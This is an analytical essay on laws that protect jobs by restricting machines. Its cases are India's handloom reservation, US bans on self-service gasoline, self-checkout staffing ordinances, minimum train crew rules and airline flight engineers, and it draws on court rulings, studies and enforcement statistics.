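All of these figures come from ministers. The Lokmat Times published those for 2018 to 2022, and the later ones are from a Lok Sabha answer, *हथकरघा उद्योग* ("Handloom Industry," 2026). A case is usually a police report that opens a criminal investigation, but the 2012–13 figure counts violations that inspectors reported. One case can involve several looms, so the share of looms used illegally is somewhat higher than the last column shows.

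The inspection effort is large. The last national survey, in 2013, found about 2.4 million power looms, according to Technical Textiles' *Powerloom Sector in India's Textiles*. If that number still holds and inspectors visited no loom twice, they reached about one in six looms in 2024–25.

Taken at face value, the table shows almost perfect compliance, but it could also mean that inspectors find few of the violations. The handloom commissioner's office sets annual targets for the number of looms inspected, and in 2005–06 the agencies beat theirs by about 1 percent. An official who has to visit a fixed number of looms has no reason to go where the violations are. Members of parliament also kept asking what the government was doing about illegal power loom goods, which suggests that their constituents were seeing more than 57 cases a year. Nobody can work out the true violation rate from these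 numbers, since that would take surprise visits to a random sample of sheds.

For decades the penalty was mild, at up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 rupees per loom, or both, according to the older text in Tilak Marg's *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985). In 2005–06 the agencies won ten convictions, about one for every 19,000 looms inspected. An owner who expected to make even a few hundred rupees more per loom from a reserved saree would have had little reason to fear a fine at those odds. Losing the loom was the more serious threat.

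The Jan Vishwas Act of 2026 changed the penalties from June 16 of that year. This general statute aimed to replace criminal punishments for minor offenses with monetary ones, according to SCC Times' *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* (2026). For reserved cloth, it halved the maximum prison term to three months and set the fine at 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom. Giving inspectors false information no longer carries a prison term. The new maximum fine is five times the old one but is worth less than 5,000 rupees was in 1985, because Indian consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since then. The new minimum may be more useful, because a court that fines an owner can no longer impose a token sum.

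Tamil Nadu has had an enforcement office in Tiruchengode, a town in Namakkal district, since 1998. After the new penalties took effect, the head of the district administration, L. Madhubalan, warned owners and weavers there that police would prosecute anyone making the 11 articles on power looms, Apparel Resources reported. He also urged them to learn the provisions of the 41-year-old Act.

### Cloth that has left the loom

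Inspectors go to the sheds because it is hard to tell from the cloth how it was woven. When a power loom copies a handloom pattern in the same yarn, an ordinary buyer usually cannot tell the copy from the original, and an official may struggle to prove the difference in court.

A government study team under B. Sivaraman described the problem in 1974, when the rules were still orders under the essential goods law. Units with four power looms or fewer could then make eight of the reserved items. Small owners passed off bigger owners' cloth as their own, and once cloth left the shed, nobody could establish how many looms its maker had. Prosecutions were rare, and owners used litigation to delay the few that officials attempted. The team concluded that the orders were "honoured more in breach than in compliance," a passage the Supreme Court later quoted. It recommended ending the small owners'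 exemption, which would mean officials had to establish only whether cloth was made on a power loom, not how many looms the owner had.

The 1985 Act provided for reserving certain cloth for handlooms, but members of the upper house saw that this would not solve everything. In the Rajya Sabha debate on *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Bill, 1984* (1985), O. J. Joseph of Kerala said that his state had handloom factories with 500 workers and power looms running in the same shed, and that traders passed off each kind of cloth as the other. Bijoy Krishna Handique of Assam said that buyers of Nagaland shawls could not recognize the real ones, and that reserving items would not rescue the weavers unless the public learned to tell the difference.

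The government has since tried to help buyers directly with the Handloom Mark, a label launched in 2006 that certifies cloth as handwoven. An app introduced in 2020 checks whether a label is genuine. The label addresses fraud, but it doesn't stop customers from knowingly buying cheap power-loom sarees.

### The power loom owners in court

Power loom owners and textile mills challenged the new Act and the 1986 order, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in February 1993. They argued that the reservation gave handlooms a monopoly, violated their constitutional rights to equality and to carry on a trade, and kept cheaper cloth from the public. They also complained that the advisory committee had not held its yearly reviews.

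*Parvej Aktar And Ors vs Union Of India And Ors* (Mohan, 1993) held that handlooms were a distinct class, that their weavers were very poor and had no other work in the villages, and that protecting them served goals the constitution sets for the state. It found no monopoly, because the order reserved only articles that handlooms had traditionally made and left power looms plenty of others. The judgment also stated that the reservation was not meant to be permanent and that the committee should meet at least once a year.

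One of the court's reasons was that reservation posed no serious threat to power looms, which had kept multiplying under reservation orders since 1950. Their growth is a good argument that the restriction was reasonable, but it is also evidence that the earlier orders had not restrained power looms much. A month after the judgment, the government told the states to enforce the reservation effectively.

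### What happened to the weavers

India's four handloom censuses counted about 6.7 million weavers and allied workers (people who wind yarn, dye it and so on) in 1987–88, 6.6 million in 1995–96, 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20. In the latest census, more than 72 percent of the workers were women, and nine in ten looms were in rural areas.

These figures are better than the ones politicians used when they passed the Act. In the 1985 debate the minister, P. A. Sangma, said handlooms employed about 10 million people, while two other speakers put the number at 3 million. Measuring the decline from Sangma's figure would make it look far worse than it was.

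Handlooms' share of cloth output fell similarly. They made 3.5 billion of the 12 billion meters of cloth that India produced in 1984–85, or 29 percent, and planners expected the share to rise to 32 percent within five years. By the 2010s the textile ministry put the share at around 15 percent.

Earnings have stayed low. About two-thirds of weaver households in the latest census earned under 5,000 rupees a month. The government reports better figures for weavers in its aid programs, but those who got electronic jacquards were already earning much more than most. Their earnings rose from 9,600 rupees a month to 15,000. Daily earnings for weavers who got a subsidized workshed rose 42 percent, from 328 rupees to 465, but their working hours rose 60 percent. If those are hours per day, they were earning about a tenth less per hour.

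This evidence doesn't settle whether the Act worked, because the Act applies to the whole country and there is no similar region without it to compare. Handloom employment would probably have fallen anyway, and the Act may have slowed the fall. The timing suggests it did, since employment hardly changed between the first two censuses, when the list had 22 articles, and fell by a third in the 14 years after the government halved the list. But India was also opening its economy in the 1990s, and synthetic cloth was getting cheaper. The government may also have removed the articles whose markets handlooms were already losing.

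Power looms seem not to have been the handlooms' only problem. Sivaraman's team estimated that each new power loom displaced six handlooms. At that rate, the 2.4 million power looms in the 2013 survey would have displaced more than 14 million handlooms, nearly five times as many as India had in 1985. Power looms must therefore be making a lot of cloth that handlooms would never have woven, or that mills used to weave. In the Tamil Nadu constituency of Erode, the number of working handlooms fell by 14 percent between 2022–23 and 2024–25, from 33,022 to 28,293, but the number of power looms fell by 25 percent, according to Lok Sabha's *प्रचालित हथकरघा और विद्युतकरघा इकाइयाँ*. Something was hurting both, and a local ban on power looms could not have protected the handlooms from it.

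### When India released products reserved for small firms

A better test exists for a related policy. From 1967 India also reserved products for small manufacturers, and by the late 1980s the list had more than 800 products. A firm making one of them could not own plant and machinery worth more than a set amount, though the policy banned no particular machine. The government began removing products from the list in batches in 1997 and removed the last 20 in 2015.

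The economists Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison used this staggered release in *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (American Economic Review, 2017). They followed factories in the government's annual industrial survey through the 2000s and compared those whose products had come off the list with those whose products had not yet. This is difference in differences with products in place of towns. They also compared districts by how much of their industry had been in reserved products before the reform, which would pick up jobs lost at one factory and gained at another nearby.

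Districts more exposed to the release had faster growth in employment and wages. The growth came from factories that started making the released products and from firms that the cap had held back, while small firms already making those products tended to shrink. The main justification for the policy had been that small firms create jobs, but on this evidence the reservation reduced employment overall.

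This result may not carry over to the 11 articles reserved for handlooms. A bigger factory usually needs only somewhat fewer workers for each unit of output, and lower prices can bring in enough new customers to make up for that. But if a power loom does the work of six handlooms, as Sivaraman's team thought, and takes as many people to run as one handloom, buyers would have to want six times as much of the cloth to keep the same number of people weaving. Some people can also lose a great deal even when employment in their district rises. The women who weave at home in villages might not get the new jobs in power loom sheds, just as Basel's guild weavers did not get the work that went to the countryside.

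### Livelihood and heritage

Defenders of the Act say it protects poor weavers' livelihoods and a craft that is part of India's culture, but these two arguments apply to different cloth.

The livelihood argument is strongest for plain goods like towels, bedsheets and blankets. People buying a towel mostly want a cheap one, so without the ban hand weavers could hardly compete with power looms. The ban also costs buyers most on these goods, and poor households buy them too. The weavers are still poor. The reservation gives them a right to make certain cloth but doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy it at a decent price. The Act's statement of reasons says that the biggest obstacle was marketing, and in 2012–13 the government set aside 24.5 billion rupees to write off the sector's debts.

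Still, the two main support programs for handlooms have a combined budget of only about 4 billion rupees for 2026–27, or some 1,150 rupees per worker. That is two and a half days' pay even at the improved workshed rate. For a weaver in her fifties with no other work nearby, a ban that only partly stops her competitors could easily be worth more than that. In that case, repealing the ban without spending much more on her would make her worse off.

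The heritage argument is strongest for products like brocaded silk sarees, where buyers will pay extra because a person made the cloth. The main danger there is fraud, which labels address without forbidding anyone to make anything. India also protects regional names, and had registered 106 handloom products this way by August 2026. The heritage argument seems weak for the army-style barrack blanket, which the Act also reserves.

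## Laws against self-service gasoline pumps and checkouts

Indian inspectors have trouble enforcing the handloom reservation because finished cloth seldom shows how it was woven. American laws against self-service gasoline are easier to enforce because people pump gasoline outdoors, at a fixed address, in front of other customers. These laws are therefore a good test of what a task limit does when nearly everyone obeys it.

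A self-service pump is an unusual labor-saving machine because a person still has to hold the nozzle. The station pays for less of an attendant's time because the driver does the work unpaid. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek 2017) groups these pumps with cash machines, airport check-in kiosks and supermarket self-checkouts. All of them let a business hand work that is hard to automate to the customer, who is sure to be there.

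### How the bans began

In the late 1940s Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and charged less than his competitors. They tried to intimidate him, and someone shot at the station from a passing car. When that failed, they formed an alliance and proposed a ban, according to The Conversation. New Jersey passed it in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. Both laws allowed only station staff to pump gasoline.

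The stated reason was mainly safety. The pumps of the time were harder and riskier to use than today's, so the danger was real, even if Reingold's rivals had other motives. The legislature gave more reasons when it re-enacted New Jersey's ban in 1989. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 34:3A-4* (2023) lists fire, toxic fumes, crime, falls and the high price of full service in other states. The legislature also found "no conclusive evidence" that self-service lowered prices for long.

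In 1968, 23 states banned self-service gasoline pumps, according to Johnson and Romeo (2000) in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*. Then pumps became safer, and the oil shocks of the 1970s made drivers more eager to save a few cents. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still had statewide bans, and drivers elsewhere bought most of their gasoline at self-service pumps. The bans in those two states slowed the spread of convenience stores, but Johnson and Romeo found that the bans gave small stations little protection.

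### Why stations obeyed

Basker and colleagues used the government's census of retailers to compare stations between 1977 and 1992. Where a ban applied, stations reported fewer than 5 percent of their pumps as self-service, compared with 70 percent elsewhere. That share may overstate violations, because some stations misreported and others, such as those serving private fleets, may have been exempt.

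New Jersey's self-service ban is easier to police than India's limits on power looms. The state has only about 3,200 gas stations, all in fixed, visible places, while India's inspectors have some 2.4 million looms to watch. Anyone driving past a station can see a violation, including rival owners who wanted the law. New Jersey Statutes' *§ 34:3A-6* (2026) also makes it unlawful for an attendant to let anyone else dispense fuel. Fines start at $50 to $250 and rise to $500 for later offenses.

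Gas stations can't easily get around these laws by relabeling, the way a workshop could call its brush machine a press. A customer holding a nozzle is plainly not an attendant. The laws also push little business elsewhere, since few drivers would cross a state line to save a few cents a gallon.

### What the ban did to prices

In January 2018, Oregon let drivers in its small rural counties pump their own gasoline at any hour. In *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, Melo (2024) compared counties with fewer than 40,000 people, where the ban ended, with larger ones, where it remained. Melo used daily prices of unleaded gasoline at individual stations from 2016 to 2019, as reported to GasBuddy, a fuel-price app, and estimated by difference-in-differences that repeal lowered the price by 4.4 cents a gallon.

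The true effect of a full ban may be larger than the study's estimate. Reiley (2023) reports in *HB 2426 A Staff Measure Summary*, written for Oregon's lawmakers, that a 2015 law had already let stations in small counties offer self-service between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., so some of the savings may have come before 2018. Reiley also notes that the later law covered only small counties in eastern Oregon. If the study counted small western counties among those that changed, including them would have lowered the estimate. The estimate could be too high if something else lowered rural prices relative to city prices after 2017. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Melo argues that repeal would save more in cities and in New Jersey, where wages are higher.

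Johnson and Romeo had put the effect at 3 to 5 cents a gallon. If those are cents of the early 1990s, they were worth about 5 to 9 cents by 2018, which is more than Melo's 4.4 cents. AAA, the motorists' association, said that Oregon's ban had not been a significant factor in the price, according to East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023). This is compatible with Melo's result, since 4.4 cents is less than 1 percent of a $5 gallon.

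### What drivers paid for each job

The average American driver used 656 gallons of gasoline in 2015. At 4.4 cents a gallon, a ban on self-service costs that driver about $29 a year.

Basker and colleagues estimated that a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants for full service and three for self-service. If lifting the ban lets such a station employ one fewer attendant and lowers its price by 4.4 cents a gallon, its customers were paying 700,000 × $0.044, or $30,800 a year, to keep one job.

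A New Jersey attendant earns about $16 an hour, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants*. That is about $28,300 a year at 34 hours a week, the average in the trade when Basker and colleagues studied it. Drivers pay $30,800 per attendant in 2018 dollars, or roughly $40,000 today, which seems to be noticeably more than the attendant receives. Payroll tax and other employment costs probably account for part of the gap.

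Basker and colleagues' data provide a rough check on the price effect. They estimated that converting a typical pump to self-service saved $1,680 a year in wages, in 1992 dollars. The pump sold 92,600 gallons a year, so the saving was 1.8 cents a gallon, or a little over 3 cents in 2018 money. The estimates based on Census staffing records and on an app's price records are therefore about a cent apart.

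The weakest assumption is that the ban keeps one job per station. The staffing data end in 1992, when most drivers still had to pay an attendant or cashier. With card readers on the pumps, a self-service station may need nobody outside. If the ban keeps two jobs per station, the cost falls to $15,400 per job. That is well below the wage, so station owners would have to be bearing some of the cost themselves. The number of jobs at stake in New Jersey is uncertain for the same reason. The state has about 7,000 attendants, but some would stay on as cashiers if the ban ended.

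There is less evidence on safety. Jefferson Public Radio (2023) reported that it was unclear how many fires resulted from misuse of gas pumps. New Jersey's legislature noted that insurers charged self-service stations more for liability coverage. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so the higher premiums are some evidence that attendants prevent accidents. But the legislature linked them to crime and falls, while the main argument for the ban had been fire risk.

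### Oregon's compromise and New Jersey's ban

Oregon ended its general ban on self-service gasoline in 2023. Stations may now make up to half their pumps self-service, but they must charge the same price at every pump. In the 16 more populous counties, stations must have at least one attendant to serve drivers who want help, while 20 rural counties let drivers fuel at any time without one, according to the Missoula Current. The ban in the populous counties has become a crew requirement, a rule setting the minimum number of people who must operate a machine.

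AAA supported charging the same price for self-service and full service because it did not want elderly and disabled drivers to pay extra for help. Drivers who pump their own gasoline therefore avoid the wait for an attendant but get no discount. The Hermiston Herald's *Self-serve gasoline is legal across Oregon* reported that fuel companies said they would not lay anyone off because they were already short of attendants. With staff still on duty and one price for everyone, repeal in Oregon's cities probably saved drivers less than it had in the countryside.

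New Jersey's association of station owners, whose industry had asked for the ban, dropped its support when the pandemic made attendants hard to find. Its president, Joe Ocello, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that rising prices and labor shortages were making stations harder to run. Yandle had listed changes in the price of labor among the things that undo a regulation, and here such a change turned the rule's beneficiaries against it. The owners had supported the ban for decades while pumps got safer, which suggests that fire was not their main concern.

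The ban has nonetheless survived, because voters like it. Nearly three in four residents opposed lifting it in a 2022 Rutgers poll. In 2019 Governor Phil Murphy said trying to lift it would be "political suicide."

This preference is reasonable. At 4.4 cents a gallon, the ban adds 46 cents to a fill-up of 10.5 gallons, the typical size in the 1980s. Many people would pay that to stay in the car on a wet January night. The same service cost drivers in other states much more. In 1987, stations in eastern Massachusetts charged 7 to 9 cents a gallon extra for full service, or roughly 15 to 20 cents in 2018 money. By 1992, full-service stations had virtually disappeared nationwide. A ban spreads the cost of attendants over every driver, so those who want service pay less for it.

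The other drivers pay for a service they don't want. A Monmouth University poll in the same year found that a slight majority of New Jersey residents would accept self-service if every station still had to offer full service. Without that guarantee, 60 percent preferred to keep the ban. Much of the public support for the ban therefore seems to be support for having an attendant available, which Oregon's law provides without banning self-service.

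### Staffing rules for self-checkouts

Lawmakers have recently applied something like Oregon's compromise to grocery stores. In 2019, Oregon's union federation proposed a stricter limit of two self-checkouts per store, but the measure never reached the ballot, according to Rosenquist and Stilley's *From Long Beach to Providence* (2026). The newer laws tie the number of machines to the number of staff and set no fixed maximum.

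Long Beach, California, was the first to regulate self-checkouts, in September 2025. Its ordinance requires larger grocery and drug stores to have one employee supervise every three self-checkouts. It also limits customers at the machines to 15 items and bars them from buying certain locked-up goods there. An understaffed store can be fined up to $2,500 for each hour and can face private lawsuits. Supporters said the ordinance would reduce theft and protect workers. Store operators called it a disguised attempt to make them hire more union labor.

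Many stores responded by closing their self-checkout lanes. The Long Beach Post reported that within weeks, all four Vons supermarkets in the city had closed theirs, with signs blaming the ordinance. A grocery workers' union official acknowledged that the closures were lawful but hoped the stores would put people back on the registers. The city later surveyed 13 affected stores and found that ten had closed their lanes completely and the others had restricted them (Donegan 2026, *Monday Morning Coffee*).

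Compliance was therefore high, but the law was meant to put more staff beside the machines, and stores mostly removed the machines instead. Managers complained of longer lines, and some chains said they were warier of opening stores in Long Beach, which would be an early form of displacement. Several operators said they had more staff around the checkouts, and unions reported lighter workloads and safer stores. These are the impressions of interested parties. Comparing thefts or cashiers' hours with those at stores in neighboring cities would provide much better evidence.

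Costa Mesa and Santa Ana adopted nearly identical ordinances that took effect in the spring of 2026. Costa Mesa's council will review its rule in 2027. In October a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one cashier for every three self-checkout kiosks (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*).

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), the first such law to cover a whole state, takes effect on January 1, 2027. One of its sponsors, Representative Megan Cotter, called it "a jobs issue." The law's one-to-three ratio counts staffed checkout lanes, not supervisors. Employees may not do anything else while monitoring the machines. The law exempts the hours before 8 a.m. and after 8 p.m.

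Stores can meet the ratio without hiring anyone. A store with twelve self-checkouts and two cashiers could open two more staffed lanes, or it could switch off six machines and keep its two cashiers. Switching off the machines would make shoppers wait longer.

The fines are also weak. A first violation brings only a warning. After that, the daily fine equals four hours' pay for the store's best-paid clerk, up to $500. A store that is one cashier short from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. saves twelve hours' pay, so breaking the rule may cost about a third as much as obeying it. But a store that is still in violation 30 days after receiving notice also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Enforcement will probably depend on that provision and on whether employees and shoppers, who can both file complaints, count the lanes.

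## Minimum crews on American trains and in airliners

Rhode Island's checkout law ties the number of machines to the number of staff. American states began applying a similar idea to railroads in the early 1900s, when they set minimum crews for trains. The unions behind these requirements called them "full-crew" laws, to imply that trains normally ran short of people, and opponents called them "excess-crew" laws. Garrett's *The Administration of the "Full-Crew" Laws in the United States*, published by the New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce in 1917, counted 22 states with such a law. States passed the most of these laws in 1911 and 1913.

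New Jersey had one of the strictest minimum crew laws, requiring six people on freight trains of more than 30 cars and five on shorter ones. Arkansas required six on freight trains of more than 25 cars: an engineer to drive, a fireman to tend the boiler, a conductor in charge of the train, and three brakemen. Missouri's legislature passed a law covering passenger, mail, express and freight trains, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Proposition 9, Minimum Train Crew Size Requirement Referendum (1914)*, but voters rejected it.

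The stated purpose was nearly always safety, and railroads did need to be safer. Between 1911 and 1915, American railroads killed about 10,000 people a year and injured 175,000. Garrett doubted that bigger crews would help. The study reviewed the causes of all 170,661 deaths and injuries in 1915 and excluded those that another crew member could not have prevented, including more than 100,000 industrial accidents in places like shops and terminals. Only 2.4 percent remained, and Garrett thought a larger crew would have prevented fewer than half of those.

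This method depends on one person's judgment of each cause, and a chamber of commerce was unlikely to publish the opposite conclusion. The percentage also makes the problem look smaller than it was, since half of 2.4 percent was still about 2,000 deaths and injuries a year.

Either side could have found a state in Garrett's before-and-after figures to support its case. Casualties in New York fell from 7,432 to 5,704 in the first year of its law, while in Pennsylvania they rose from 9,563 to 12,213. New Jersey's fell by 147, but 124 of that decrease came before the law took effect. Casualties rose and fell in states without a law too.

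### Firemen without fires

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to keep the fire burning. Diesels have no fire, but when railroads began to buy them, the firemen's union negotiated a national agreement in 1937 that put a fireman on practically every diesel, and later contracts renewed it. By the late 1950s the railroads had replaced nearly all their steam engines but still employed tens of thousands of firemen.

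The railroads called this featherbedding, which means making an employer pay for more workers than the job needs. They said the work rules they wanted to abolish cost them around $600 million a year. A presidential commission reported in February 1962 that freight locomotives, and the yard locomotives that sort and assemble trains, rarely needed a fireman for safety, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). The unions rejected the findings, and a national strike loomed.

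On August 28, 1963, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, which it had never before imposed in peacetime. On November 26, the board ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary," as Time reported, and that railroads could eliminate 90 percent of the jobs. Both union members of the board dissented, according to The Harvard Crimson (1963). The board sent the question of the size of the rest of the crew back to the parties to negotiate, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964).

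The award let firemen with at least ten years' service keep their jobs until they retired or left, and most of those with two to ten years stay until the railroad offered them comparable work. It also barred a railroad from running a yard engine without a fireman until it had fitted the engine with a dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go. For those engines, the board in effect replaced a crew requirement with a safety standard that a machine could meet.

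The board found no evidence that firemen "are being paid to do nothing," as the word "featherbedding" suggests, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted that passage in 1968. Firemen watched the track and signals, helped with repairs, and could take over if the engineer fell ill. But the board argued that in most cases somebody else aboard could do these things. A useful job can therefore cost more than it is worth, and most arguments over crew size are about whether it does.

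The award expired in 1966 and the fight resumed. In 1972 the union agreed to let the fireman's job die out, except as a way to train engineers. This was 35 years after the national diesel agreement, and the last fireman retired many years later. By the end, the agreement was a poor way to keep trains safe, but it had given one generation of railroad workers most of a career.

### Extra men at the state line

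Congress had not overridden the state laws, so Arkansas could still require a fireman whom the federal award had made unnecessary. Trains passing through the state stopped or slowed at the border to pick up extra men and dropped them off at the other side. A railroad that rerouted its trains to avoid the law would have had to give up its customers in the state.

In 1958 Arkansas voters decisively rejected a proposal to repeal the state's minimum-crew laws. The laws applied only to companies with long lines, so their cost fell mostly on interstate railroads. All 17 railroads that ran wholly within Arkansas were exempt, while 10 of the 11 interstate railroads had to obey the freight train rule. The state defended the distinction by arguing that trains on short lines were slower.

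The railroads sued, and a federal trial court found that the extra men had "no substantial effect" on safety. The Supreme Court reversed, calling the evidence conflicting and holding that legislatures, not judges, should decide how much safety is worth paying for. Accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966 while railroads were cutting crews under the award, though the increase could have had other causes.

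Legislatures repealed the state laws, and the unions gave up other crew jobs by contract. In the 1980s railroads replaced the caboose, the crew's car at the back of the train, with an electronic device on the last car. They paid brakemen to leave and the remaining crew to accept the change. The average crew fell from about five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, an engineer and a conductor. Railway Age's *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size* looked back on these disputes and concluded that no union had ever done more than slow a new technology.

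### How two became the federal minimum

No federal rule set a minimum crew for trains until 2024. The effort to write one began after a crude oil train derailed and exploded in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013, killing 47 people. The train's one-person crew had parked it on a slope for the night without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled away. A month later the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety. The committee's working group could not agree.

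In March 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed requiring at least two crew members on trains, with exceptions. In May 2019, during President Trump's first term, it withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe. It also declared that the withdrawal overrode any state law on crew size. California, Washington and Nevada sued, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*. In February 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the withdrawal. The court reasoned that the FRA had effectively authorized one-person trains nationwide after asking for public comment only on requiring two people.

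The FRA tried again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor of its proposal. That figure probably reflects how well the unions organized. The final rule took effect on June 10, 2024. Six railroads and two trade associations challenged it, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one.

By then Trump was president again, and his administration defended the rule. BLET, the engineers' union, gave him full credit. He also backed a bill that would write a two-person minimum into law. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that a House committee voted 54 to 11 in May 2026 to add it to a highway bill, as Trump sought union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. The railroads said the wider rail safety measure would cost them billions and raise consumer prices,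 according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

The highway bill had stalled by June (Bloomberg Government, *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing*, 2026). In July the chair of a key Senate committee leaned against attaching the rail measure to a temporary extension of existing highway law (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). BLET wants a statute because a new administration can rewrite a regulation.

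### Who may still run a train alone

The exceptions depend on the size of the railroad and on its cargo.

- Small and mid-sized freight railroads that had run one-person trains for at least two years before June 2024 may continue, even with hazardous materials. They must notify the FRA, adopt certain operating rules and install alerters.
- Small and mid-sized railroads may start new one-person operations on the same terms if the trains carry no hazardous materials.
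- The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start hauling hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval. They must submit a detailed risk assessment and show that the operation would be at least as safe as with two people. The public gets 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days.

The railroad at Lac-Mégantic was small and hauled crude oil with one person aboard. A similar American railroad could qualify for the first exception if it had run such trains for two years. The FRA first proposed a flat ban on one-person trains carrying such cargo but dropped it from the final rule.

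All main-line trains of the largest railroads already run with two or more people, so the rule changed almost nothing when it took effect. The FRA estimated that it would cost $6.6 million over ten years, nearly all of it for paperwork and none for conductors' wages. *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reports that the railroads told the court labor costs would surge and called the rule one of the most consequential in the industry's history.

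They were counting savings they had hoped to make later. If a conductor's pay and benefits come to $120,000 a year, and the rule makes railroads keep a thousand conductors they would otherwise have cut, it costs them $120 million a year, about eighteen times the FRA's estimate for the whole decade.

That cost depends on how the FRA treats requests for approval. The majority thought that the railroads had only speculated when they called the standard nearly impossible to meet. Luczak's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* reports that the editor of Railway Age agreed with the railroads that the rule makes new one-person operations extremely difficult. If the FRA approves requests readily, the rule will cost little, as the agency estimated, but it will protect few jobs and the unions will have little to celebrate. If the FRA never approves them, the rule will protect many jobs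 and cost far more than the agency told the public.

### Is a second person safer?

The FRA pointed out that some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which makes them harder to handle, and that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. Research the agency had sponsored described the engineer and conductor as a "joint cognitive system," a team in which each catches the other's mistakes. The agency also listed eight safety tasks that conductors perform but positive train control, which automatically stops trains to prevent certain collisions and derailments, does not. Only a second person can set hand brakes along the train while the engineer stays in the cab, or uncouple cars to clear a road crossing for an ambulance.

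Railroad workers sent in accounts of accidents they had avoided. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

In dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch pointed out that the FRA had not named any accident that a one-person crew had caused. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented Lac-Mégantic. The FRA's other main example was a 2013 collision at Casselton, North Dakota, where crew members kept an oil fire from getting worse. The trains there had crews of two and three, so the case shows that extra people can help after a crash, but not that they prevent one. The National Taxpayers Union argued that requiring two people would discourage railroads from adopting technology that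 makes trains safer.

Neither side's statistics show whether trains need two people aboard. ASLRRA (2026), the association of small railroads, reports that train collisions per million train-miles have fallen by 65.5 percent since 2000. Most trains had two people aboard during that time, so the fall does not show that one would have been enough. The rise in accidents from human error also occurred mostly on trains with two people.

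A useful comparison would match one-person and two-person trains on similar track with similar loads. Nobody has good data for this, partly because the FRA's accident form records how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended adding that number. The new rule requires railroads with special approval for one-person crews to report safety data each year, which may eventually provide the evidence that regulators should have had before they made the rule.

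The judges split over how much the missing data mattered. The majority held that an agency may guard against rare disasters before they happen, because statistical certainty would come only after crashes. Branch did not dispute that the FRA could change its position, but she objected that it had not adequately explained why the evidence it found insufficient in 2019 was now sufficient, and that its cost estimate left out the largest cost. The majority answered that the 2019 decision no longer counted as a policy after the Ninth Circuit struck it down, and that the FRA had given good reasons in any case.

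### Europe's lone drivers

Most European freight trains carry only a driver, and many passenger trains in Britain and Germany also have just one person operating them. Their safety devices include a pedal or button that the driver must keep working to show that he is alert. European railways have a good safety record, so running trains with a lone driver is not reckless everywhere.

European freight trains are seldom longer than about 750 meters, so help can reach a broken coupling quickly, but walking the length of a three-mile American train takes an hour. Many American lines also cross remote country. The mining company Rio Tinto has run ore trains more than two kilometers long with nobody aboard since 2018, but on its own railway in the Australian outback.

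One accident supports both sides of the argument. In July 2013, the same month as the Lac-Mégantic disaster, a fast train left the track on a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain and killed about 80 people. The driver was alone in the cab and missed the point where he should have braked. But he was on the phone with the train's conductor, so a second crew member had helped to distract him. Automatic braking on that curve would probably have prevented the crash regardless of crew size.

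Cutting train crews caused long disputes in Britain. British Rail's new driver-only trains between Bedford and London stood idle for about a year before entering service in 1983. When the Southern rail company moved the job of closing the doors from guards to drivers in 2016, the strikes lasted well over a year. The drivers' union settled for a promise of a second trained person on board, though trains could leave without that person in exceptional circumstances. Previously, they could not leave without a guard.

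### The third seat in the cockpit

Airlines cut their crews in much the same way. Large airliners of the 1940s could carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines dropped the last two as radios and navigation equipment improved. The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a panel behind the pilots. But from 1948 American regulators required one on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds.

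When jets arrived, the pilots' and flight engineers' unions both claimed the third seat, and some airlines flew with four people in the cockpit to satisfy both. A presidential commission helped bring the number back to three in the early 1960s. In 1965 the regulator dropped the weight limit and began setting the crew for each type of plane by measuring its pilots' workload, so manufacturers could eliminate a cockpit job by designing planes that reduced that workload. Douglas built the DC-9 for a crew of two, and Boeing did the same with the 737, though union contracts kept a third person in the 737 cockpit at some American airlines, including United.

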